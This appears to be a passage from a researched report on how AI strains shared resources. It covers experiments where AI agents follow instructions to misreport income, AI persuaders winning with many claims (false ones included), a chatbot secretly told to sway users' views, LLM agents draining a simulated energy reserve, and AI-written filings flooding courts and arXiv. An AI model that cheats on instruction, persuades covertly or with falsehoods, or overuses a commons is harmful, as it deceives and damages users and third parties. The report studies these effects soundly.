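The researchers repeated the test with a task about tax. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, 35% of which went to the Red Cross. When told to hide all the income, AI agents did so 61% of the time and human helpers 26%. Both declared the full amount in 35% of cases, but the human helpers more often compromised by hiding only part of it (39% of cases, compared with 4% for the AI agents).

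In the tax task, people also asked the AI to be slightly more dishonest than a human helper. On average, they wanted the AI to declare 83% of their income and the human to declare 85%. A difference of that size would lose a national tax authority a lot of revenue.

The researchers then tried to stop the AI agents from cheating by adding one of three warnings: a general statement that dishonesty was unfair, a statement that misreporting a die roll was dishonest, or a ban on misreporting die rolls under any circumstances. They put each warning either in the system's background instructions or at the end of the user's message. GPT-4 mostly became honest with any of the six combinations of warning and placement. In the die-roll task, the three newer models kept cheating in most cases unless the ban came at the end of the user's message. That remedy is hard to use widely because a company would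 have to foresee each kind of fraud and write a separate ban for it.

All four models date from 2023 and 2024 and have since been replaced by their developers, so current models may refuse more or less often than the 95% figure suggests. The 40% figure for people probably understates how often employees obey, because a helper in the experiment gave up only a small payment by refusing, while an employee may lose a job. If so, employers would gain less by replacing their staff with AI.

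Köbis has since begun to study a question related to the die-roll experiment: how delegating to AI affects cooperation. RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026), an announcement from the German research centre where he works, gives the first results of a programme designed for 3,200 participants. In three games in which players can cooperate or look after themselves, people cooperated less when they delegated to AI. In a fourth, in which one person decides how much money to give another, people gave more when they delegated. People were also more likely to delegate again if doing so had earned them more money. RC Trust gives no percentages, so the size of these effects is unknown.

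Delegation can also increase cooperation. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues studied a game in which players risk losing their money unless their group pays enough into a shared fund. When the choices were limited to a few options, people who programmed an agent to play for them contributed more than people who played themselves. But the groups that used agents did not reach the target more often, because small errors in the programs left some groups just short.

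### Debate champions against a chatbot

A dishonest tax return takes only one obedient helper, but a campaign to change public opinion takes many skilled persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could replace such persuaders. Its four experiments covered almost 19,000 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three, paid survey participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically 14 minutes long, with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was an AI or a human. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

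| Human persuaders | Number | Opinion change they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After coaching, they moved opinion by 9.7 points, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance, and the AI still moved opinion by 4.1 points more.

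The AI's advantage came from speed. It sent an average of 294 words in under a second, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

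False claims seemed to work about as well as true ones. People who received a higher share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied. An actor with a weak case and no skilled speakers can therefore compensate by making many claims, and a reader needs far longer to check 37 claims than an AI needs to write them. The researchers did not assign true and false claims at random, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from the test in which they slowed the AI down.

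In the fourth experiment, the AI competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. Each participant could give away any part of a £1 bonus. On average, those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than people who had chatted about something else, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more.

Most of the effect on opinion did not last. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on a second decision about four and a half months later. These results are reassuring about lasting changes in belief, but a fundraiser or fraudster needs someone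 to agree only once, and a political campaign can reach voters just before they vote.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Everyone in those experiments had agreed to have a conversation for money. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes while its owner secretly tries to change their minds.

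The researchers built a chatbot much like the popular commercial ones and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After people had used it for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for the next eight weeks. For one group, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary version. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

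Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion on a $1,500 monthly government payment to everyone by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The hidden effect could be zero, since its margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. A more precise scale based on three questions suggests that it was real but tiny, about a tenth as large as the effect of the open conversation.

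In a separate test, both models that the chatbot used substantially changed people's views on basic income in a single conversation. The main difficulty was finding a chance to bring the subject up. Velez and colleagues had picked basic income because it touches on jobs and money, which people discuss far more often than abortion or immigration. Even so, only a third of the users in the hidden-argument group had encountered the subject after five weeks. The researchers then added suggested topics and an economic news story to the chatbot for all users, but by the end 40% of the hidden-argument group had never seen the message. The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations.

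The estimated effect was small even among people who received the hidden message, at about twice the whole group's average but less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received more than twice as many arguments but did not change their minds more. A typical hidden argument was also short, with 54 words about basic income compared with 212 in the open conversation.

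However, comparing 1 point with 21 exaggerates the lasting difference. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it ended, but some of the hidden arguments were weeks old by the final survey. Among users who had given the chatbot a chance to make its argument in the last 24 hours, the effect of the hidden arguments was almost three times the average. This could be because the effect fades, though those users may also have differed from the rest in other ways. If the open conversation's effect faded as much as it did in the British experiments, only a few of the 21 points would remain after several months.

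### Secrecy or force

The two sets of experiments suggest that a company would find it hard to influence its users strongly without being noticed. An AI persuades well when it argues at length and the other person keeps listening, but users would notice if a chatbot did this unasked. Even when the chatbot was more restrained, users rated it as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they did not use it noticeably less during the study. Outside auditors could also detect secret influence by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and comparing its answers.

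Scale can partly make up for a weak effect. If 50 million voters used such a chatbot, a 1-point shift would move half a million people. Velez and colleagues accept that effects of this size could matter in a close election, but they expect smaller effects on subjects where people already have firm opinions. Nazi radio gained the party about three points in five weeks, but it could campaign openly and had no rivals on the air.

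Very few actors own a popular chatbot. Others would have to reach people in ways that the experiment on hidden argument did not test. For example, a campaign could run thousands of fake accounts that pose as ordinary citizens and argue openly for its position in text messages or online forums. The British participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine, and the AI still moved their opinions by about 13 points.

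Such a campaign would need strangers to stay for a 14-minute argument without being paid. Neither team measured how many would, and that number probably matters more than how persuasive the AI is. If one person in 100 stayed and the AI moved them by 13 points, the average effect on everyone it contacted would be 0.13 points. Hackenburg and colleagues note that online messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. Campaigns can also use AI to write articles instead of holding conversations, as state propaganda sites have done.

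Tailoring the argument to each listener may add less than many people fear. Velez and colleagues cite earlier research in which political messages aimed at particular groups had only modest effects. Making many claims may work about as well as tailoring, since a listener who hears 37 of them is likely to find at least one convincing.

Fraudsters can succeed by persuading a far smaller share of their audience than political campaigns need. The junk-email campaign that sold drugs to one reader in 12.5 million would have done very well with an AI that raised more than three times as much in donations as professional fundraisers, even if almost everyone ignored it. But the experiment involved a real charity and a £1 bonus, and people may be harder to persuade when a stranger wants their savings.

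### AI agents and a shared resource

In all these experiments, a person set the AI's goal and the AI dealt with other people. AI agents may also deal mostly with one another, for example when each manages electricity or computing power for a different owner. If every owner wants only a reliable supply, the agents face the same problem as the herders.

The starting point for this research is GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues described in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In one version, five AI agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes. Each month they decide how much to catch and then discuss it, and the remaining fish double in weight up to the lake's limit. The group can therefore catch 50 tonnes a month (10 per agent) indefinitely. Most groups ruined the resource, many of them in the first month, and even the best model sustained it in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents overused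 it more when they could not talk, and did better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

GovSim showed that AI agents often fail to preserve a commons, but not how much pressure it takes to make them fail. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a simulated electricity reserve that refills according to the same equation as the fish stock in the Gordon–Schaefer model.

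In each run, four agents, all copies of one language model, each managed the supply of one electricity user, who also generated power. Each user had 7.25 kilowatt-hours to spare in the daytime and needed 10 at night, so even after storing the spare power, each was 2.75 short. To meet their full demand, the four users needed 11 kilowatt-hours a round from a shared reserve, which started with 30 and could hold 60. An agent could also switch off up to 3 kilowatt-hours of its user's demand each night. If the reserve ran short, the users had to buy expensive power from the grid.

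The researchers told each agent to keep its own user supplied throughout the run and warned it that draining the reserve would reduce future capacity for everyone, including itself. They did not tell it to cooperate or protect the reserve. The agents could not communicate or see what the others had taken, and did not know the run would last 24 rounds.

The demand ratio is the amount the users wanted divided by the most the reserve could replace in a round. The researchers changed the ratio by making the reserve refill faster or slower. They measured overuse by the reserve gap, the average shortfall below half full, the level at which the reserve refills fastest. A gap of 0 means the reserve never ended a round below that level, and a gap of 0.5 means the shortfall averaged half that level.

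At ratios of 0.8 and 1.0, the agents kept the reserve almost perfectly, and no model's average gap exceeded 0.005. At ratios above 1, all three models overdrew it. The last two rows of the table are the researchers' calculations for purely self-interested users who give different weights to the future.

| Users of the reserve | Reserve gap at ratio 1.1 | Reserve gap at ratio 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.132 | 0.394 |
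| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.355 | 0.576 |
| Calculated, weight of 0.90 on the next round | 0.356 | 0.582 |
| Calculated, weight of 0.95 on the next round | 0 | 0 |

At a ratio of 1.2, the agents emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs. More than 90% of the power users had to buy from the grid came in the second half of the run, so the agents harmed the same users they had supplied well at first.

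They could have avoided this with modest cuts. At that ratio, the users' demand was 11 kilowatt-hours a round, and the reserve could replace at most 9.17. If each agent had cut its use by about half a kilowatt-hour a night, out of the 3 it could spare, the reserve would have stayed roughly steady.

### Short-sighted or merely selfish

Hardin's herders ruin the pasture by acting sensibly, because each bears only a fraction of the damage. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argue that the AI agents' behavior does not fit this explanation. With only four users, who all came back every round, each agent's future supply depended heavily on the reserve. A selfish user who cared enough about later rounds would have protected the reserve.

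To show this, the researchers calculated what four self-interested users would do if each made its best choice given what the others were doing. Their choices depend on how much they value later service. If each round counts for 95% as much as the one before, service 24 rounds ahead is worth 29% of service now, and the users maintain the reserve. If each round counts for 90% as much, service 24 rounds ahead is worth 8%, and they drain it. At both ratios, the agents' results were close to those of the less patient users, even though the agents had been told to keep the supply going for the whole run.

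The researchers therefore call the agents' behaviour short-sighted and conclude that self-interest alone does not explain it. They do not claim to know the cause, which could be poor planning, a misunderstanding of how the reserve refills, or a failure to coordinate.

The agents' uncertainty about when the run would end may also have mattered. An agent that expected a one-in-ten chance of the run stopping after any round would have good reason to value each round only 90% as much as the one before. Draining the reserve would then be a sensible response. The researchers point out that the agents drew heavily from the start, which rules out a last-minute rush but not a constant expectation that the run might stop.

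Another of their tests suggests that impatience does not fully explain the gaps. They made the reserve refill faster and raised demand to keep the ratio at 1.2. The calculated gap for the less patient users fell to 0.193, but the agents' gaps rose to between 0.63 and 0.72. The agents were either far more impatient than those users or, perhaps more plausibly, bad at judging how much the reserve could replace.

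More reasoning effort, which might help if misjudgement is the problem, helped only one of the three models. At a ratio of 1.2, it reduced Gemini's gap from 0.455 to 0.102. GPT's gap rose from 0.394 to 0.463 and Grok's barely moved, but both changes could easily be due to chance. Two of the three models are small, cheap versions, so larger ones might plan better.

### No people and no conversation

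The energy experiment had no human comparison group, so it cannot show whether AI agents are worse than people at sharing a reserve. People also often overuse a shared resource when they decide alone and cannot talk. In laboratory experiments by Ostrom and colleagues, students who could discuss their plans did much better, even though nothing forced them to keep their promises. The AI agents could not discuss their plans, and nobody monitored what each took or punished those who took too much. The experiment therefore tested open access, not a governed commons like Törbel's pasture.

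The agents also had nothing of their own to lose. Their only feedback was the numbers in their next prompt, whereas a person whose lights go out has a strong reason to change course. In a real power network, engineers would probably notice a falling reserve and step in before it was empty. But agents that trade electricity every few minutes could complete 24 rounds in an afternoon, leaving the engineers little time.

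Giving agents a way to govern themselves may not be enough either. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025), AI agents paid into a shared fund and chose between a group that could punish low contributors and one that could not. Ordinary language models overwhelmingly joined the group that could punish, and free-riding fell. Most of the models trained to reason at length joined the other group, contributed less, and earned less, both individually and collectively.

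## Public institutions under a rising load of AI-assisted submissions

Courts, benefit offices and scientific journals have limited staff hours for checking what people send in. These hours are a shared resource that can be used up, like the simulated reserve that the AI agents drained in the energy experiment. Shah (2026) argues in *An Epidemic of Writing, a Famine of Reading* that AI lets people produce text with almost no effort, while they can read no more of it than before.

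It is hard to tell how much of a court's rising load comes from AI, because the law, the economy and the number of judges may all change while people are starting to use chatbots. Experimenters can avoid this problem by changing one thing at a time.

### Eighty-four possible floods

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for floods in 13 areas of government in each of 12 countries. A language model with web search suggested 2,288 services that might be affected. Other model calls then gathered and criticised the evidence on nearly all of them, in up to five rounds, and a person made the final decision on each. Only 84 cases, in 11 jurisdictions, met all three conditions:

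- AI could plausibly make the service easier to use.
- An official statement or another good source described a change in what people submitted.
- The government body itself, or a reputable outside source, attributed the change to AI.

Officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases, and only outsiders, such as news outlets or legal publications, blamed it in the other 26. Nineteen cases involved courts and other legal services, ten involved complaints to regulators, and nine involved benefits. In 87% of cases, people used a language model to write legally sophisticated text and handled the rest of the process themselves. Submissions became longer or more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50. Both happened in 42.

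Schmitz and colleagues found no sign yet of AI agents using government websites on their own, but such agents would be hard to notice. Although an official can recognise a chatbot's prose, an online tick-box form looks much the same whether a person or an AI completed it.

Schmitz and colleagues make no claim about how much of the increase AI caused. Only 25 of the 84 cases have yearly figures, and of the 12 services whose figures they plotted, only some began to surge around the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. They argue that any other explanation would require officials and journalists in many countries to have made the same mistake independently. But they included a case only if someone had blamed AI, which weakens this argument. Officials also read the same news, and an agency with a backlog may prefer to blame something outside its control.

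Correctly identifying AI text shows that the sender used AI, but not whether they would have made a submission without it. The 84 cases are good evidence that many kinds of offices now receive AI-written text and that some struggle with it. They don't show what share of services has a problem or how much smaller the load would be without AI.

### The German social courts

Germany's social courts hear disputes over unemployment benefit, pensions, health insurance and disability. Benefit claimants pay no court fee and don't need a lawyer, so the effort of writing a claim was one of the few limits on how many were filed. Schmitz and colleagues cite a 55% rise in caseload in 2025, which some of these courts attribute largely to AI.

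One court's own figures allow a closer look. Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026) covers a court that serves about 2.3 million people.

| Duisburg social court | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ordinary claims | 10,146 | 8,865 | 9,770 |
| New urgent applications | 861 | 705 | 1,080 |
| Judges (full-time equivalent) | 32.5 | 31.3 | 29.4 |
| New cases per judge | 339 | 306 | 369 |

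Urgent applications, which ask for a provisional ruling within weeks, rose by 53% in 2025. The court attributes the increase largely to AI. Many applicants had no lawyer, and their filings were often extremely long and sometimes cited judgments that don't exist. Judges must find the legal point in each filing and check whether the law it describes is real.

The court's report also contains reasons for caution. Ordinary claims made up about 70% of the extra cases, and the court blames AI only for the urgent ones. Some of those arose because a regional authority had changed how it approved assistants for children in daycare. New cases per judge rose by 21%, but about a third of that rise came from the court having fewer judges. The court also received slightly fewer cases than in 2021, and the average claim took 13.7 months, down from 14.8 the year before.

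Statewide increases are smaller still. Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026) reports 66,308 new claims in North Rhine-Westphalia in 2025, 9% more than in 2024 but far fewer than the 89,384 in 2018. In Hesse, Sozialgerichtsbarkeit Hessen (2026) reports a rise of almost 20% in 2025, after several years of decline, and says the rise continued in the first quarter of 2026. The 55% figure is much closer to Duisburg's rise in urgent applications than to the rise in any of these totals, so it may describe urgent cases only.

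The rise accelerated in 2026. *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) cites figures from welfare and lawyers' groups on disputes with jobcentres, the offices that pay basic unemployment benefit. Between January and July, objections rose by 31% on the year before, court claims by 19% and urgent applications by 125%. The groups blame harsher decisions. In an August interview with Rath (2026), reported in *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*, the president of the Federal Social Court blamed AI and warned that it could block the courts.

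Either harsher benefit cuts or chatbots could explain the figures. Someone who loses a whole month's benefit can't wait a year for a judgment, so harsher cuts would raise urgent applications most. But a chatbot that tells every user to ask for an urgent ruling would have the same effect. The German federal government said in a 2026 reply to a parliamentary question, published by the Bundestag, that it had no concrete findings on a current increase in AI-written filings.

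### Lawsuits without lawyers

A better test compares people who have lawyers with people who don't. A recession or a new law should increase lawsuits from both groups, while a free chatbot should matter most to people who would otherwise have to write their own papers. Futurism reports that people without lawyers, excluding prisoners, long filed about 11% of lawsuits in US federal courts. By the end of 2025 they filed nearly 17%. The two researchers who found the change think AI chatbots are the likely cause. Higher legal fees could also push people to represent themselves, but the share had long been steady, so fees would have had to jump suddenly to explain the increase.

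British employment tribunals, which hear complaints against employers, are receiving more claims while their capacity falls. *Generative AI in the Employment Tribunal* (Penningtons, 2026), a law firm's summary of official statistics, reports that new claims by individuals rose by 39% in the year to March 2026, while the tribunals completed 12% fewer cases. The open caseload grew by 55%. *Drowning in slop* (Freedman, 2026) reports that tribunals are now scheduling hearings for 2029.

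AI seems to account for less of the backlog than an *Economist* editorial, reprinted in part by The Living Library, claims. Suppose a tribunal used to receive and complete 100 cases a month. If it now receives 139 and completes 88, its backlog grows by 51 a month, and 12 of those come from slower work. AI can explain at most the other 39, and only if nothing else led more people to complain. The tribunals had already been falling behind for several years.

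### People claiming what they are owed

Many of the people who add to these queues have valid claims. In Duisburg, 33% of the claims that ended in 2025 succeeded at least in part. Sell reports a similar rate for court claims against jobcentres across Germany. When jobcentres reversed their decisions after an objection, 51% of the reversals were due to their own errors or omissions. Someone who uses a chatbot to recover a benefit that an official wrongly withheld may make the next person wait longer, but is not damaging a shared resource out of greed.

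The Duisburg court says that people turn to AI because they write poor German or can't find a specialist lawyer. According to the parliamentary paper, Germany has about 1,600 lawyers certified in social law, compared with more than 11,000 in employment law. Easier access also increased demand before chatbots. Schmitz and colleagues cite a Boston app for reporting potholes and other problems to the city that raised the number of reports by 33%.

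If most of the extra claims were hopeless, the success rate should fall. In Saxony, claimants won 21.2% of the cases that social courts decided in 2025, down from 23.4% in 2024, according to Medienservice Sachsen. A fall of that size would occur if the courts decided a tenth more cases and claimants lost all the additional ones. But the rate had already fallen from 26.3% in 2022 to 23.4% in 2024, and it excludes cases that ended in a settlement or because the authority gave way. The figures are therefore weak evidence that the quality of claims has dropped slightly.

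Some governments have come to rely on eligible people not claiming benefits. Freedman argues that modern states ration their services through difficult procedures, often deliberately. Britain's benefits ministry bases its budgets on the share of eligible people who have claimed in the past. If AI helps the rest to claim, the ministry will face higher benefit spending as well as a backlog of claims. In such a case, the self-interested actor may be the government that saved money by making its forms hard to fill in.

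An increase in the number of submissions should therefore be judged differently from an increase in their length. More submissions can mean that more people are getting what the law promises them, but extra length helps hardly anyone. Some letters to the German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages, when a claimant with a good case would be better off submitting two. But a chatbot's user has little reason to cut the text, because the judge is the one who has to read it. Excess length probably accounts for most of the waste, and length or complexity grew in nine-tenths of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected.

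Some cases in the collection involve deliberate abuse, though these are less common. In Brazil, people applied for disability benefits using medical certificates forged with AI. In the United States, organised groups filed mass challenges to other people's voter registrations. Such groups benefit from the burden their filings create, as companies can when they pay for comment campaigns.

### Papers, grants and computer code

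Science depends on people who check other people's work, often without pay. At arXiv, a free website where researchers post papers before journal review, volunteer moderators screen every submission. According to Gault (2026), monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then two years to roughly double again, to 40,363 in September 2026. Computer science submissions grew sixfold in those last two years.

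In October 2026, arXiv limited each author to two new submissions a month and three under consideration at a time. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors were sending many poor papers and taking up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' time. Good papers could wait days or weeks as a result. These authors fit the description of self-interested actors well, because they gain longer publication lists while moderators do the work and other authors wait.

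The cap was arXiv's fourth new restriction in about a year. It had stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science, required new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and announced a one-year ban for authors who submitted careless AI text. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). A cap is easier to enforce because nobody has to decide who wrote a paper. It should hardly affect most researchers, who write far fewer than two papers a month. However, five co-authors could submit ten a month by taking turns as the submitter.

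Some of the growth is good research. arXiv allows authors to use AI, and some of them now produce sound results faster. Monthly totals count those papers together with padding.

Journals have more direct evidence about who is writing. *GenAI is not breaking academia. It highlights what was already broken* (2026), a post by the management scholar Leonhard Dobusch on the blog governance across borders, describes a study by the journal *Organization Science* of its own submissions. Submissions have risen by 42% since ChatGPT appeared, AI-generated writing accounts for nearly all the growth, and the quality of the writing has declined. More than 30% of the journal's reviews also seem to involve AI, and editors find those reviews harder to act on. The estimates of AI use rely on detection software, which makes mistakes, but a journal's comparison of its own papers from before and after 2022 is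 much stronger evidence than an official's impression.

Grant applications have grown even faster. Dobusch reports that the European Research Council received 7,710 proposals for its 2027 grants to early-career scientists, 60% more than the year before. The projected success rate fell from 8.8% to 4.8%. It would have fallen to about 5.5% even if the council had planned as many grants as in 2026, so the extra proposals explain most of the drop and a tighter budget explains the rest. Each applicant had good reason to apply, but together they lowered every proposal's chance of success and increased the reviewers' work by more than half.

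Volunteers who maintain free software have to check proposed code changes and reports of security flaws. Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, compares the flood of these submissions to an attack that shuts down a website by sending it too many requests. In January 2026, the maintainers of curl, a free program that transfers data on billions of devices, stopped paying for reports of security flaws because fewer than one in twenty of the previous year's reports had described a real flaw. A few months earlier, however, a researcher using AI tools had sent them a list of possible flaws that led to dozens of repairs.

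Better AI will not necessarily shorten these queues. A program can search for flaws continuously, but a maintainer still has to confirm each one, write a fix and check that it breaks nothing else. If every report were correct, maintainers would have more work, because they could no longer reject most reports. An unread security report is also more dangerous than an unread letter to a ministry, because an attacker with a similar tool may find the same flaw before the maintainers fix it.

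### Copying the archives, and the case for calling it enclosure

AI companies also draw on shared archives directly, by copying them to train their models. The text is a public good that copying doesn't use up, but the computers that deliver it have limited capacity. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth used to download its images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024, mainly because of automated programs collecting material for AI. Such programs made up about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the traffic that takes the most resources to serve. People tend to read popular pages, which take fewer resources to deliver, while the programs copy unpopular pages too.

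arXiv has a similar problem, though its cause is less clear. In May 2026, Maltzan (2026), in *Quick Update on API Usage and Rate Limits*, told programmers that very heavy automated use was straining arXiv's servers, without naming AI companies as the source. He said that arXiv would probably start requiring access keys.

Williams, an astrophysicist, thinks Hardin's pasture is the wrong comparison for this, because powerful people took the English commons before any collapse from overuse. Between about 1600 and 1800, in a process known as enclosure, landowners turned common land into private property and marked it off with hedges and ditches. Villagers who had grazed animals and gathered firewood there lost those rights, and many eventually became factory workers.

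Williams argues that AI companies do something similar with knowledge. They train models on the work of millions of people, which provides most of the models' value. The companies hope for trillions of dollars in revenue, but the largest payment so far to the writers is a settlement of about $1.5 billion over books. AI also gives the volunteers who maintain the shared record so many bad submissions to handle that they become discouraged. Wikipedia's editors have responded by prohibiting nearly all contributions written with a language model.

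Williams acknowledges that the main difficulty with the comparison is that anyone can still read Wikipedia after a company has copied it, whereas a villager could no longer use a common once it was fenced off. He also grants that AI contributes something in return, including new mathematics, and that enclosure sometimes brought the prosperity its supporters promised. He still considers the cases alike because in both a few people grow rich from common wealth and weaken the community that sustained it.

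Evidence could settle whether public archives are being weakened. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human visits to Wikipedia had fallen by about 8% in a year, and partly blamed AI tools that answer questions from its articles without sending readers there. Fewer readers could mean fewer editors and donors, but later figures would be needed to show a decline in either. The archives may also end up restricting access themselves. If they require keys, logins or payment to keep out AI companies' programs, students and small research groups will face the same barriers, even though no company ever claimed to own the text.

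### Three explanations of the same strain

Researchers disagree about why institutions are struggling, and the remedy depends on who is right. The legal scholars Hartzog and Silbey blame the technology itself in *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025). They argue that AI erodes expertise, cuts decision-making short and isolates people from one another, and they call current systems a "death sentence" for institutions such as universities and the free press. Hendrix stresses in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* (2026) that the harm Hartzog and Silbey describe comes mostly from AI working as its makers intended rather than from misuse.

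Hartzog and Silbey write mainly about what happens when institutions rely on AI for their own work, so figures on incoming mail can't test most of their argument. The figures are evidence against imminent collapse, though. Schmitz and colleagues judge the strain so far to be moderate, and Duisburg's judges cut the average waiting time during the surge. A reviewer at Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship, finds Hartzog and Silbey's warnings apt but their remedies generic.

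Dobusch thinks AI does the most damage where academic life was already in trouble. More than a decade ago, applicants in one round of Australian medical grants spent about 550 working years on their proposals, and only 21% succeeded. A 2016 simulation suggested that journals' decisions would become close to random as submissions grew. The British tribunals, with their long-standing backlog, fit Dobusch's account better than the Duisburg court, whose backlog had fallen by about a quarter between 2018 and 2024, before the urgent applications arrived.

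In *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, the computer scientist Narayanan lists 50 kinds of communication, from insurance claims to letters to the editor, in which the effort required used to limit the number of messages. Recipients could also use that effort to judge the sender. The best evidence for this is a study of five million cover letters on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. Applicants who used AI were 51% more likely to get a reply, but the link between how closely a letter matched the job and whether the employer replied became 51% weaker. A tailored letter was now weaker evidence that the applicant cared about the job, so employers relied more on work history, which newcomers lack.

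Of the three explanations for the surge, lost friction is the best supported, because researchers have measured it and it explains surges at well-run institutions as well as failing ones. Dobusch's argument concerns why the old friction may not be worth restoring. The effort of writing a claim in formal German filtered out people with weak claims, but also people who wrote German poorly.

### Remedies, by speed and by whom they shut out

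Governments had responded to AI in 56% of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, usually in small ways. They introduced their own AI tools in 21 cases, made submission harder in 14, and redesigned part of the service in 13. Schmitz and colleagues expect barriers such as fees to be enough to stop most surges in submissions, because such barriers worked against earlier surges. But nobody has yet measured how well the new responses work, and the quickest remedies tend to exclude the most people.

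| Remedy | How soon it works | Who may lose out |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | Quickly, where people can already pay online | Poor applicants, including those with good claims |
| Cap on submissions per person | Quickly, if the office knows who is submitting | People with many genuine cases |
| Identity check | Quickly with a national digital identity, otherwise over years | People without documents or digital skills |
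| More staff | Slowly, because staff need funding and training | Nobody directly, but taxpayers pay |
| AI screening | Fairly quickly for sorting, slowly for decisions | People whose unusual cases the software misjudges |

Germany is debating whether to charge people who bring cases to the social courts. Saxony and Hesse proposed such a fee in November 2026, and a welfare association objected, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Immer mehr KI-Klagen an Sozialgerichten* (2026). The newspaper taz reported the next day that the state justice ministers had called for measures against AI-written urgent applications, possibly including a fee.

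A €30 fee would be trivial for a law firm but would equal several days' food money for someone whose benefit has stopped. A third of claims against jobcentres succeed at least in part, so many of the people who paid would be victims of an official's mistake. Courts could refund successful claimants, but they would still have to find the money first. The fee also wouldn't discourage long filings, since a 4,000-page filing would cost as much as a short one.

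Caps on submissions per person restrain heavy users without affecting most people, so they suit arXiv, where a few authors cause much of the trouble. They would achieve little in a social court if the extra load comes from thousands of people with one case each. Enforcing a cap also requires identifying each submitter. Estonia, Denmark, Singapore and South Korea already have compulsory digital identities, so their agencies could enforce one automatically.

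Hiring more staff is the only remedy in the table that excludes nobody, and it would help regardless of what caused the rise in submissions. But it is slow, and the number of judges in Duisburg and the number of cases completed by the British tribunals were both falling.

AI screening has the best chance of keeping up with AI-assisted submissions, because it gets cheaper as they do. Email survived spam largely through automatic filters. But screening errors can do far more harm in court than in a spam filter, since overlooking a valid claim may leave a family unable to pay rent. At an event covered by the Bayerische Staatszeitung, lawyers in Bavaria's ruling party favored AI assistants for judges, while a court president said that the constitution reserves the decision itself for a human. The writer Cory Doctorow, in Pluralistic's *The bureaucratic AI arms-race is mutually assured destruction*,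 expects both sides to lose if agencies use AI to answer AI-assisted submissions. That could happen if careless automatic refusals led to automatic appeals. Software that only sorted the mail or checked whether a cited judgment exists would carry much less risk.

For grants, Dobusch recommends choosing at least some of the winners by lot, as Austria's national science fund already does in one programme. A lottery would save reviewers' time and remove the advantage of polished prose. Because entering would be easier than ever, a lottery would not reduce the number of proposals and would probably also need a cap on entries.

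Other remedies reduce the load without discouraging good claims. The NRV (2026), an association of German judges, proposes a simple online route into the social courts that helps people state their case. A form with fields for the decision, the date and the reason for urgency would replace long letters and might make chatbots unnecessary, though building such systems can take years. In the Netherlands, firms had been filing objections to official property valuations on behalf of homeowners and collecting fees for the work. Dutch legislators stopped the firms from collecting those fees on certain types of requests, which removed their reason to file in bulk but left homeowners free to object themselves.

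## Companies and individuals: reported cases

Many people who send AI-written claims to courts and benefit offices are owed what they ask for. That is harder to say of a company that pays for thousands of letters against a pollution rule, or of a man who plays his own songs millions of times to collect the royalties. The private gain and the shared loss are both identifiable in cases like these, but AI's contribution is often unclear.

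### Gas heaters in Los Angeles

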